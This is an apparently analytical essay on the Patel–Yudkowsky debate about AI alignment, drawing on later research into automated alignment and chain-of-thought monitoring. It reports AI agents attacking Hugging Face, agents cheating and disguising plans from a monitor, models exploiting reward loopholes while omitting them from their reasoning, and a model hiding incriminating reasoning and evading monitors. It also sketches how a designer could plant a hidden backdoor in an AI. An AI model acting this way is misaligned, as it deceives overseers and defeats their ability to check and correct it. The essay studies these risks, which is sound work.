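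Carlsmith defended his argument with the example of Bob, who ate out on Saturday in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If that is all you know, you should think he probably ate Chinese. You might then learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting would have misled you about that, but Chinese is still a sensible guess for Saturday. Carlsmith agreed, though, that real evidence of Bob's tastes would quickly outweigh counting restaurants, and that evidence about what training favours would outweigh counting in the same way.

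There is a little such evidence from a video game. Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. When they moved the coin in just a couple of percent of the training levels, the agent learned to go for the coin. Yudkowsky is right that a system can do perfectly in training and still learn the wrong goal. But astronomically many other wrong goals would also have fitted the altered training, and the agent learned none of them. The fix did depend on someone noticing that the original training couldn't distinguish going right from going for the coin.

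Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising by itself is "perhaps 0.1% or less". Their case doesn't support a number that low. Refuting an argument for a high probability removes a reason to believe it, but doesn't automatically give us a reason to believe a tiny one. They do offer some reasons to think networks are biased against scheming, but only briefly. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle clues.

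### One number for two kinds of not knowing

Patel says only that he isn't convinced doom is more than 50% likely (2:35:00), and perhaps a single probability was the wrong thing to argue about. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. You might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, based on the sides you have seen. But you know only that at least one of the six sides has a star, and as many as four could. Lohn calls the 1/6 your Belief and the 4/6 the Plausibility, and the gap between them comes from your ignorance of the other three sides rather than the randomness of the roll.

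By this method, a 25% chance of catastrophe could mean that someone has strong evidence for and against it, or has almost no evidence and thinks nearly anything could happen. Lohn argues that policymakers need to know which. This describes Patel's position rather well. Yudkowsky would object that ignorance doesn't leave the question open, because most of the die's unseen sides are bad. To know that, he would need to know something about how the die was made, so his objection depends on the argument about training.

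### "Name three. Name one."

The fourth premise is why Yudkowsky asked Patel for three goals, or even one, that human flourishing would satisfy best. He put this in terms of a *utility function*, a score for every possible state of the world (3:03:29). Patel answered with his zoo, and when that failed, he complained that he had been asked for possibilities, not predictions (3:04:10).

Patel responds that this is the same as his own earlier demand for a specific utility function that was incompatible with humans (3:04:22). Yudkowsky says it isn't, because nearly all utility functions are incompatible with humans, so he can pick one at random and be wrong about the details without being wrong about the result (3:04:32). If the earlier premises hold, Yudkowsky is right and Patel has the harder job, but their dispute is about whether those premises hold.

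The demand also assumes an AI that is trying to get the highest possible score, and many goals aren't like that. An assistant whose goal is to finish your tax return by Friday, using only the files you gave it, gains nothing from a world without people and could meet its goal equally well in billions of worlds that contain them. Yudkowsky could reply that a system with only small goals won't do the work companies want from it, or that somebody will soon build one with larger goals. Those are serious objections, but they depend on what people will build rather than on counting.

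Earlier in the interview, Yudkowsky says that once a hopeful scenario takes more than about five words to describe, the extra details have pushed its probability down to basically zero (0:23:57). That is a fair point about any single scenario, but it applies equally to grim ones, such as a solar system full of staples. To compare hope with doom, you have to add up the probabilities of all the hopeful scenarios and all the grim ones. He believes the grim total is vastly larger, and he needs the counting argument to show it.

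### The rapture, grey goo and the first replicator

Patel handles ignorance about the future differently, by assuming that things will stay roughly as they are. This is the first of the numbered reasons he gives at 2:35:00. He distrusts reasoning from first principles when it leads to wild conclusions, and he wants "ironclad reasons" before he expects the world to become very different (2:36:11).

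Yudkowsky answers that what Patel thinks of as normal has existed for only a tiny fraction of the universe's 13.8 billion years, and that a great deal has changed in the last 20,000 (2:36:31). Patel objects that this argument proves too much, because a theologian could use the same history to defend the rapture, the belief that God will carry the faithful up to heaven (2:37:28). Yudkowsky replies that his forecast, unlike the rapture, wouldn't break the laws of physics.

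Patel then picks an example that breaks no physical laws, an argument that tiny self-copying machines will outcompete everything that doesn't copy itself, so the world will almost certainly turn into goo (2:38:42). Yudkowsky jokes that something like this did happen, with life, but Patel's point still holds. An argument about the end of the world can look plausible at every step and still be wrong, and the strangeness of history doesn't help you tell a good argument from a bad one. Patel says that one kind of weirdness in the past doesn't justify expecting an entirely different kind (2:39:31).

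Yudkowsky then points to a strange conclusion that Patel already believes (2:40:04). At first, he says, the universe contained only things that formed by accident and lasted as long as they held together. Then something that could copy itself formed by accident, and copying eventually led to creatures intelligent enough to design other intelligent things. He asks whether the long-run future belongs to things that copy themselves or to intelligent things that design other intelligent things, and Patel agrees that it is the second. Yudkowsky says that the scepticism Patel used against the rapture would rule out that conclusion too: "Your skepticism disproves too much, my friend." Patel calls this "actually a really good point", though he says it leaves open how and when the change happens (2:42:19).

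Patel was right to concede, because a presumption that strong would have ruled out most of history, but he hadn't agreed to doom. People might still exist in a world full of designed minds, and might even design some of them. Yudkowsky's own best hope is for people with enhanced intelligence. "How and when" also deserved more attention than Patel's "blah, blah, blah," because his presumption works very well for next week and badly for the next million years. AI might transform the world within decades, and it's hard to say how reliable the presumption is over that period.

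### Possible, but nobody will try it

Some of Yudkowsky's pessimism is about how humanity will act rather than about AI goals. Patel asks why he doesn't see even a 1% chance that AI could help make people smart enough to solve alignment themselves (2:56:56). Yudkowsky answers that the technical chance is over 1%, and then that it is even over 10%, if humanity looked in just the right direction (2:57:03), but he doesn't expect it to look there. He doesn't put the chance that the world shuts down dangerous AI work above 50%, nor the chance that it would have an exit strategy if it did. Even then, people would have to carry out the plan competently and take any warning signs seriously.

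Yudkowsky's numbers don't give a total, because he means 50% as a ceiling on each of those two chances and 10% as a floor on the technical chance. At exactly those values, the product would be 2.5%, which is more than Patel asked for. With a technical chance of 10%, the total is below 1% only if he puts the combined chance of a halt, a plan and a competent attempt below 10%. He probably does, since he expects things "to continue on largely as they have".

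Yudkowsky himself warns against relying on this sort of multiplication. He recalls the forecaster Nate Silver listing six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and giving each less than an even chance. That put Trump's overall chance below 1 in 64, but he won the nomination. The stages in the AI case aren't independent either, because a world that had managed to halt AI would already be more careful than ours, and so more likely to have an exit strategy.

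Yudkowsky never gives a single overall probability of survival. He says he takes some comfort from the idea that other civilisations will make it in a large enough universe, but he expects that you'd have to look a long way to find one that survived by anything but "the wildest flukes" (2:11:21). He and Soares take much the same view in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website for their 2025 book. They write that AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone, but that the book's title isn't meant to express complete certainty. They compare the title to what you might say on seeing a friend raise a vial of poison.

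Yudkowsky's "0%" at 0:16:06 therefore applies only to the hope that ordinary training on human text will happen to produce a good goal. Experiments on language models could change that number, but we can't learn from them whether governments would stop and try another approach. Someone who agreed with everything Yudkowsky says about AI goals, and trusted governments completely, could still conclude from his figures that there is a better than one in ten chance that such an approach is technically possible.

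## Could AI of roughly human ability help to solve alignment?

The approach that Yudkowsky gives a technical chance of over 10% uses AI to make people smarter, so that they can solve alignment themselves. Patel would also let the AI work on alignment directly, an idea he comes back to several times (0:41:17, 1:07:15, 2:55:14). He argues, roughly, that AI has improved gradually from one GPT to the next, so it will probably spend a while at about human level. During that time people could ask it for alignment methods, and they would only need to recognise a good method, not invent one. The next model would then be better aligned and could help align the one after it.

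Yudkowsky calls this "the nightmare application for alignment" (0:41:32). His objections to the separate parts of the argument vary a lot in strength.

### A year at human level

He concedes the most on the first part. He says he now expects AI to stay near human level for longer than he once did, and that GPT-4 had already done so (0:38:58). Asked how long this might last, he shrugs (0:43:55). Later he allows that people might get a year, and asks how they would use it to avoid dying the year after (2:52:31).

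Patel has two reasons for expecting AI to stay near human level for longer. The first is that a human-level system can't improve itself just by tidying its code, because each big improvement takes another billion-dollar training run (0:40:33). Yudkowsky answers that this stops mattering once AI systems are better than people at building AI (0:40:57). Patel's second reason is that progress might slow down just above human level because the models learn from human text (2:52:52).

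Yudkowsky's counterexample to the second reason is a list of hashes (2:53:38). A hash function turns any piece of text into a short code. Computing the code is almost instant, but with a good hash function the only practical way to recover the text is to guess until one guess produces the code. Some web pages list such codes, each followed by the text that produced it. Suppose the text is eight random lower-case letters. There are about 209 billion possibilities, so a model that can't reverse the code can do no better than give the right text a one in 209 billion chance. A computer powerful enough to try them all would get it right almost every time, which no human could do.

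Patel is right to agree (2:54:31), but the example shows only that predicting internet text can require more than human ability. Gradient descent can't realistically teach a model to reverse hashes. Yudkowsky allows that the internet may not contain enough of the more useful difficult text, such as experimental results, for current methods to learn from. Progress could therefore still slow down because the hard examples are too few or too hard.

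If GPT-4 counts as near-human, the period has lasted three and a half years. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company now has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it, and over the previous six months more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. So the stage Patel had in mind, with AI that can do serious research, may only just be starting, and we can't tell from the years since GPT-4 how long it will last.

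Patel also hopes that AI will get better than people at science before it gets good at seeking power, because its makers train it on scientific papers and don't train it to gain power (2:55:14). The record so far isn't encouraging. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents organised an attack on Hugging Face, while the best research agents that outsiders tested couldn't write an acceptable paper. These were different systems, and breaking into a company is much less than taking over the world, but hacking is one of the abilities Patel would have wanted AI to gain late.

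### Is a good plan easier to check than to invent?

Patel says that in most domains verification is much easier than generation (0:43:56). Hashes are about the purest example, since finding the eight letters behind a hash may take 209 billion guesses, while checking a proposed answer takes one calculation. Yudkowsky accepts this for most domains. For example, a laboratory can check an AI's prediction of how a protein folds by examining the real protein with crystallography (0:44:03). But he says checking is easy in such cases because people can try the answer out or already know what a good answer looks like (1:16:10). He thinks neither is true of a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

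Yudkowsky's first reply is about testing what an AI proposes (0:44:40). In his scenario, an AI proposes a method and correctly predicts how a system built that way will behave while it is "passively safe", meaning too weak to kill anyone whatever it wants. The engineers then make the system stronger, until their safety depends on its goals, and they die. Yudkowsky compares this to an investment adviser who asks for all your money and shows you a toy model that he says works exactly like his real strategy (1:15:22). However carefully you check the toy model, you have to take the adviser's word that it resembles the real strategy.

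Patel answers that he wouldn't trust the toy model blindly, and claims only that checking it is easier than making it (1:15:56). That is probably true, but it doesn't make the check reliable. A chess beginner would find it easier to judge a grandmaster's move than to come up with it, but would still judge it badly.

He could have answered better with his own point about gradual progress. If each system is only slightly stronger than the last, engineers can compare the method's predictions with what happens at every step, and may notice that the method is going wrong while the damage is small. Yudkowsky's scenario needs the behaviour to change suddenly somewhere between "can't kill you" and "can". That would happen with a system that hides its goals until it can win, but probably not with one that has ordinary faults.

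Yudkowsky's second reply is that effective altruists (people in a movement that tries to do good by careful reasoning and funds much of this research) have argued for ten years about whether to believe him or Paul Christiano. He says that both are honest humans, yet nobody can work out who is right. He asks how the same people would cope with aliens who might be lying.

Patel thinks the dispute would be easy to settle if each man had a concrete proposal in pseudocode, a rough outline of a program (0:45:53). Yudkowsky doubts it, because the code won't show what a system does when it becomes dangerously smart (0:46:08). He is surely right about language models, where the code people write only sets up the training. But a judge who can't settle a debate can still make himself hard to fool by refusing every plan he isn't sure of, though he might also turn down the plan that works.

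At 1:09:15 Patel suggests asking the AI for a mathematical proof that its method works. Yudkowsky says anyone who can state the theorem is already 99.99% of the way there. A computer can check a proof, but it can't check that the theorem states what people wanted. For example, a system could come with a flawless proof that it will never let the number of living humans fall, and still keep everyone unconscious in a tank. If the AI chooses the theorem as well, people have to rely on its explanation in ordinary language, which Yudkowsky calls "the weak point where everything falls apart" (1:09:40).

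The 99.99% figure looks too high, because nobody knows how to prove much of interest about a network with billions of numbers, even when the theorem is easy to state. But his point about trust doesn't depend on the figure, since people can't safely leave it to the AI to state the theorem.

Yudkowsky also says that voting on plans would make matters worse, since the AI would learn to exploit the voters (1:07:36). To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI writes 1,000 plans, 100 of which would work, and reviewers accept all the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. They accept 100 good plans and 45 bad ones, so an accepted plan has a 69% chance of working. Now the company trains the AI on the reviewers' votes. If the AI learns to write bad plans so convincing that half of them pass, the reviewers accept 450 bad plans, and the chance drops to 18%. Training might also teach the AI to write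 more good plans, which would raise the chance again. The result depends on whether being right is easier to learn than being persuasive, which is likely to vary with the kind of problem.

### A bargain with a mind that doesn't exist yet

Patel doubts that a human-level AI could plant a flaw that harms people only a version or two later (1:09:49). Yudkowsky answers using *logical decision theory*, a theory of rational choice that he helped invent (1:10:17).

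The standard puzzle is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so under the usual theory both betray and end up worse off than if they had both cooperated. Under logical decision theory, a player should choose as if he were deciding for everyone who reasons the way he does. Two players who know they think alike can then both cooperate without communicating.

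Yudkowsky imagines that the rest of humanity has locked him in a box and asked him to design a superintelligence. He would give them a design that looked reasonable but led the machine to adopt this theory as it reflected on itself. The machine would then realise that he built it this way because he predicted it would reward him in return, and that he wouldn't have built it if it were the kind of mind that didn't. So it would reward him. The two would have made a deal without ever communicating, and reviewers who had never heard of the theory wouldn't know what to look for.

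Patel said that this made no sense to him (1:11:23) and that he couldn't evaluate it (1:13:31). His failure to check a concrete idea that a human was explaining to him is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's point, because a few minutes of live conversation is a poor test of what specialists could do in a year. The trick also requires the designer to predict how a far more intelligent mind will reason about him, and Yudkowsky admits that he isn't smart enough to do this. An AI that could do it would hardly be at the human level Patel was asking about.

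Patel asks why Yudkowsky hasn't used such abilities to take control of the AI race (1:17:26). Yudkowsky says that he is too stupid to solve alignment and so too stupid to take control, and that he wouldn't do it anyway, because he learned from science fiction "to not be a jerk" (1:18:28). He argues more broadly that anyone able to solve alignment must already think about how minds deceive and take over, since a solution has to prevent those things. That is plausible, but an AI could think about those things without being inclined to do them, just as a detective thinks about how to commit murder.

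### Did Oppenheimer have a choice?

Patel's favourite example of a brilliant person who did as he was told is Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that built the atomic bomb (1:23:06). When Yudkowsky objects that Oppenheimer later regretted it, Patel says he would be happy with an AI that had regrets and still did what people asked, but Yudkowsky advises against making that the plan.

Yudkowsky thinks Oppenheimer complied because he had no better option. He suggests offering Oppenheimer a genie that grants every wish for the future of the galaxy and seeing whether he turns it down (1:24:48). A bomb designer can't make a bomb that "destroys the whole world and gives you the moon" (1:27:00), but the designer of a superintelligence might manage something like that. Patel doubts that Oppenheimer would have used such an option, and agrees that this is because Oppenheimer's interests were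 aligned with humanity's (1:28:45). Yudkowsky says that if the AI's interests are aligned too, there is no problem, but that this assumes what the AI was supposed to help achieve.

Oppenheimer's case can't show whether good values or a lack of options made him comply, because both applied. He wanted the bomb built before Germany got one, and the army watched him closely. A better case, which neither Patel nor Yudkowsky mentions, is Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the same laboratory who wanted the Soviet Union to have the bomb and had a way to help. He passed on the design and confessed only in 1950. His official work was good, so checking his calculations would not have exposed him. Fuchs is a fairly clear exception to Patel's claim that we don't see very smart scientists secretly pursuing their own ends (1:24:30), though the great majority of Fuchs's colleagues kept the secret.

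Yudkowsky then argues that an AI too weak to have any options its makers would dislike is no cleverer than the scientists they already have, so they could give the job to those scientists instead (1:26:16). Patel has no good answer, but he could have pointed out that a company can copy a human-level AI thousands of times and run it day and night. Even if no copy could do anything a good researcher couldn't, many cheap copies could get through work that humanity otherwise wouldn't do.

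### Smarter people instead

Yudkowsky and Patel come closest to agreeing at 2:56:02, when Yudkowsky asks why everyone wants AI to do the alignment homework and nobody talks about using it to enhance humans. Patel says he would be fine with either.

Yudkowsky had sketched the idea earlier (0:41:32). An AI would study people's genomes alongside their achievements, work out which proteins matter, and suggest a treatment that makes adults smarter, since there isn't time to raise smarter children. This AI would need to understand biology, while one that worked on alignment would need to understand AI design, human psychology, computer security and how to win conflicts, which is much more worrying. People could also test whether a treatment had worked. He would aim for a level of intelligence at which anyone acquires a *security mindset*, the habit of looking for ways a system could fail or be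 attacked (2:56:20).

Yudkowsky still thinks the attempt would probably kill everyone, because an AI that really understands biology is dangerous too. The year he grants Patel would also be too short to develop such a treatment, test it, and give its recipients time to solve alignment. His alternative therefore depends on the worldwide halt he had called for in TIME, whereas Patel's proposal is meant to work without one.

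### Research with a score

In 2023 neither man could point to an AI that had done alignment research, but by 2026 there had been several experiments. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes one in which nine copies of Claude looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker one as its teacher. The weak teacher stands in for humans supervising something smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full potential. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

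Their best method also worked on mathematics (0.94), but less well on programming (0.47). Anthropic then tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training system and found no statistically significant improvement. Nobody had lied, but the method did well in the first tests and failed on a stronger model, which is a harmless version of what Yudkowsky described.

In August, a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to fix in small open models, including deception, flattery and power seeking. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote up a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The score measured how much of the distance to perfect behaviour the method had covered on three to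 five tests. It was a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero, however well it did on the others.

The agents reduced all ten faults. The improvements also appeared on a test the agents had never seen and, for nearly every fault, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one test to optimise, however, the improvements didn't carry over.

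For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human one for all seven. The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues readily say, because the humans never got to see a score and try again, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic illustrates the result with deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and people 20%. But the 20% is the average of six people's proposals, and Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best of them. The difference in cost is perhaps more telling. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, which partly answers Yudkowsky's question about why anyone would use a human-level AI when there are already humans.

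A smaller trial comes closest to Patel's chain of helpers. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. So a weaker model can do useful alignment work on a stronger one, at least when the difference in ability is small and people have already decided what to measure.

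None of this tests the case Yudkowsky had in mind, because every model involved was too weak for a mistake to be fatal and the agents could see from a score whether they had succeeded. In 2023 he made an exception for alignment work that people can verify beforehand, such as interpretability (1:14:36). Chen and colleagues chose their ten faults because benchmarks for them already existed, and they warn that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Their paper's title is also more cautious than the title of the version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

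The agents gave a little evidence about lying to the checker. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of those eight came near the top of the rankings. The monitor could read the agents' reasoning, and the agents weren't trying very hard to hide what they were doing.

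### Research without one

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested AI agents on research that had no numerical score to improve. They gave Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and $3,000 to spend on running the model. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed similarly. This is early evidence, because the test covered only two questions and the graders knew that a machine had written the papers, but neither grader thought the decision to reject was close.

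Agents also fall short on some tasks that do have a score. In *When AI Designs AI* (2026), agents matched or beat the best human method in 10 of 72 trials, and 8 of those 10 were on the same task.

The AI reviews in the study by Kirgis and colleagues are relevant to Patel's claim about checking. Across fifteen rounds, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. Here criticism does look easier than research, as Patel would expect. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts, and nobody yet knows whether this one would recognise a good paper.

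### Honest mistakes

Nearly all of Yudkowsky's examples involve an AI that lies. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, raises a similar worry while assuming that no agent is deceiving anyone. It considers almost exactly Patel's plan, in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe.

The difficulty, they argue, is that some research tasks have no clear standard of success, and human judgment about them is reliably wrong in certain ways. One such task is deciding what a test on a safe model implies about a dangerous one. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes people notice. An agent may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, it might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

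Combining the results is just as hard. Ten papers might each suggest that the next model is safe. But if all ten assume that a model's behaviour comes from the character it plays, and that assumption is wrong, none of them is good evidence of safety. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists believed light was carried by an ether until later experiments corrected them. Alignment researchers may not get such a correction, because they could discover their error only by releasing a dangerous system.

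This is a stronger objection to Patel than the decision-theory example, since it doesn't depend on the AI being a genius. It also shows why small steps are less reassuring than they seem. If each safety assessment had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, ten in a row would all be right only about 60% of the time. The real chance could be higher, because a later, more capable system might catch an earlier mistake, or lower, because a model that inherits its predecessor's blind spots will probably approve the same errors.

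Some of this can be tested safely. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them. They also suggest asking non-experts with AI help to judge work that experts can grade. If the non-experts did well, that would support Patel on the part of the argument that the studies with scores don't cover.

### What are you going to do with that year?

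OpenAI answers Yudkowsky's question as Patel does. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028 and hopes that it can also do alignment research. OpenAI admits that it doesn't know how to get safely all the way to AI that improves itself, and that alignment may not keep pace. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

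OpenAI's figures from the summer are a small example of how a company uses a delay. From 20 July to 6 August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI used most of the computing power in its reinforcement-learning experiments with Astra-class models to test safety and security improvements. On 7 August it restricted Astra further because of the model's hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing power for those experiments fell by 59%, but growth in similar work on other models made up about 85% of the drop. OpenAI doesn't say how much of that work was on alignment.

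## Can people read what a language model is thinking?

Engineers could check an AI system's work more easily if they could read the thinking behind it. Patel suggests that language models already allow this (0:49:35). He thinks a model has to spell out its thoughts as it goes because it writes one word at a time. Yudkowsky answers that people just get one black-box output after another, and tells him, "You're really reaching here" (0:49:54).

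Patel then argues, more carefully, that if you needed a complete plan in your head before every word, you would struggle to form plans you weren't willing to put into words (0:50:24). He thinks this makes it harder for a model to plan a scheme without people seeing it, but doesn't solve alignment (0:50:57). Whether he is right depends on how much a model can work out between one word and the next.

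### What can happen between two words?

Nearly all the leading language models are *transformers*, networks made of a tall stack of layers. To choose the next word, a transformer turns each word of the text so far into a long list of numbers and sends the lists up through the layers, each of which alters them. The top layer's numbers give the probabilities for the next word. The program picks a word, adds it to the text and starts again at the bottom. Each trip up the stack is called a *forward pass*.

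The model doesn't start from scratch for each new word, as Yudkowsky points out (0:53:30). The program saves what each layer worked out for earlier words, and a layer can look up what the layer below it worked out for any of them. But these results only travel upwards, so a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it down as a word. This is what Yudkowsky means by a "triangle of limited serial depth" (soon afterwards mistranscribed as "serial death").

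Suppose a model has 100 layers, each layer can do one step of a calculation, and a problem takes 300 steps that each need the result of the one before. However long the prompt is, the model can do at most 100 steps before it has to write something down, so at least two intermediate results must pass through the text. A word chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits, as much as sixteen yes-or-no answers, while the layers pass each other thousands of numbers. A long calculation therefore has to pass, a little information at a time, through text that people can read.

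Yudkowsky asks whether Patel would worry much more if somebody added a *recurrent neural network*, or RNN, to the model (0:51:09). An RNN passes a list of numbers from each step to the next, so it could keep reasoning without writing anything readable. None of the 300 steps in the example would have to appear in the text. Patel says that sounds plausible. Yudkowsky meant the question as an objection, but it supports much of Patel's point, because if hidden memory would make scheming easier, scheming must be at least somewhat harder without it.

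### Does Napoleon think before he thinks?

Yudkowsky's main reply is that a model can't predict what a person will say about his plans without predicting how he plans, so the ability to plan must be inside the network (0:53:30). Patel asks how a model playing Napoleon could make Napoleon's plans if it produces "Hello, I am Napoleon the Great" one word at a time (0:56:02). Yudkowsky asks whether Napoleon plans before he speaks. Patel says the model's output is more like Napoleon's thoughts, and "Napoleon doesn't think before he thinks" (0:56:30). Yudkowsky replies that the model learns from Napoleon's words, and has to predict his thoughts to predict the words.

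In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a model planning in this way on a small scale. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The pattern for "rabbit" was active inside the model before it began the second line, and it then wrote a line that led up to that word. When the researchers suppressed the pattern, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". So Yudkowsky was right that a model can have a plan it hasn't written down.

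Yudkowsky went too far, though, when he said that the system has planning as powerful as that of the people it imitates "whether it's got a scratch pad or not" (0:55:33). He had agreed a few minutes earlier that GPT got smarter with pencil and paper (0:50:19), and a model that needs the paper to solve a problem doesn't have all of that ability in a single pass. Without the paper, it may predict Napoleon's next remark quite well, but probably not what he concluded after a night studying his maps. Penalizing that error in training doesn't guarantee that the model can learn to avoid it.

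Patel's argument therefore holds better for some schemes than others. A model could easily decide within one pass to lie, but a plan to take over a company's computers, with fallbacks for everything that might go wrong, would probably need many more steps.

### MIRI's zombies

Yudkowsky took the idea of readable reasoning seriously before Patel raised it. He says his institute's Visible Thoughts Project aimed to make language models think out loud where people could watch, and calls it "a small ray of hope" (0:51:46). For the project, the institute tried to get human writers to record their thoughts as they told a story.

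MIRI (2021) offered $1.2 million for the recordings. Each was to be a text adventure of about 1,000 steps, in which a player types actions and a narrator describes what happens. In the sample, the player is a student at a magical academy that zombies are attacking. He hears a shout. According to the narrator's notes, it came from Morven, a fire mage who has just met a zombie, and the player's roommate recognizes her voice but doesn't know about the zombie. The roommate then says he hopes she isn't about to set the academy on fire.

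MIRI hoped that a model trained on enough of these stories would write such notes before each piece of story and use them to write it. People could test this by changing a note and seeing whether the story changed. Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for alignment plans that depend on readable thoughts, but he and Yudkowsky wanted to find out how much the method could achieve. They estimated that 100 adventures would take about 30 million words and twenty years of writers' time.

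On the podcast Yudkowsky says the project lacked money and staff and was moving too slowly. In the announcement, MIRI had said that its main limit was a shortage of people able to run such projects, and that it hoped the prize would attract one. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the project was closing because it had produced neither the dataset nor the new organisation, and the field had moved on.

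### Models with a notepad

By then OpenAI had found a way to get visible thoughts without hiring any writers. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) dates the first convincing results to mid-2023, a few months after the interview. The method produces what companies call *reasoning models*. A company gives a model problems with checkable answers, lets the model write any amount before answering, and rewards right answers. The model learns to write notes that help it, called its *chain of thought*.

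This made Patel's argument much more important than it had seemed in April 2023. His closer comparison, with Napoleon's thoughts, now fits better because the model uses the text to think. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) also gave a proper argument for his intuition. The paper has 41 authors, many of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever endorsed it. It argues that in a transformer any long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the text, and that people can usually read this text because the model learned to write from human writing.

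Korbak and colleagues distinguish models that can't do a hard task without writing their reasoning down from models that could do it silently but usually write something anyway. The second kind's notes are useful but much less reliable. Korbak and colleagues also say that models caught cheating have often written about it openly in their notes, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

The way companies train reasoning models helps people read the models' thinking. If training rewards only the final answer, a model gains nothing by making its notes look innocent. Using RLHF to reward pleasant outputs removes that advantage for the outputs, as the experiments on flattery and manipulation showed. Korbak and colleagues warn that penalising bad thoughts directly could remove it for the notes too, since the model might learn to stop writing those thoughts down while still acting on them.

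OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only what it does. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is an example. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford told Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, that the agents' written reasoning was one of the only ways anyone could piece together what had happened. Patel spoke of people "being able to see" a scheme, but that helps only if someone is reading the reasoning, and in this case people pieced it together after the attack. OpenAI has since said that it is investing heavily in reading agents' reasoning as they write it.

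### How often do the notes leave out the real reason?

Readable notes are also less useful if they leave out what drove the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often this happens. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its notes mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's notes mentioned it 25% of the time, and those of DeepSeek's R1 39%.

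They also trained models on tasks where a planted loophole earned the reward without the right answer. The models learned to use the loophole more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

Lindsey and colleagues saw something similar inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When it added 36 and 59, one set of internal patterns estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

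These results count against Patel's first claim, that a model has to articulate itself as it proceeds, more than against his more careful one. Following a hint or adding two small numbers takes so little reasoning that the model didn't need to write it down. A monitor reading the notes will probably miss many small acts of dishonesty but could still catch a long plan. Korbak and colleagues admit that nobody knows whether the most serious harms require long plans, especially once people trust AI systems with more important jobs.

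### What changed with Astra

This protection got weaker in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, says that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there.

OpenAI measured this control by asking models to change how they wrote their reasoning while still solving the problem. When the reasoning was around 1,000 word pieces long, GPT-5.5 did as asked in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. OpenAI's earlier *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that such control was poor. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes escape its monitors when told to try. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi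 quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version is better at this in some tests.

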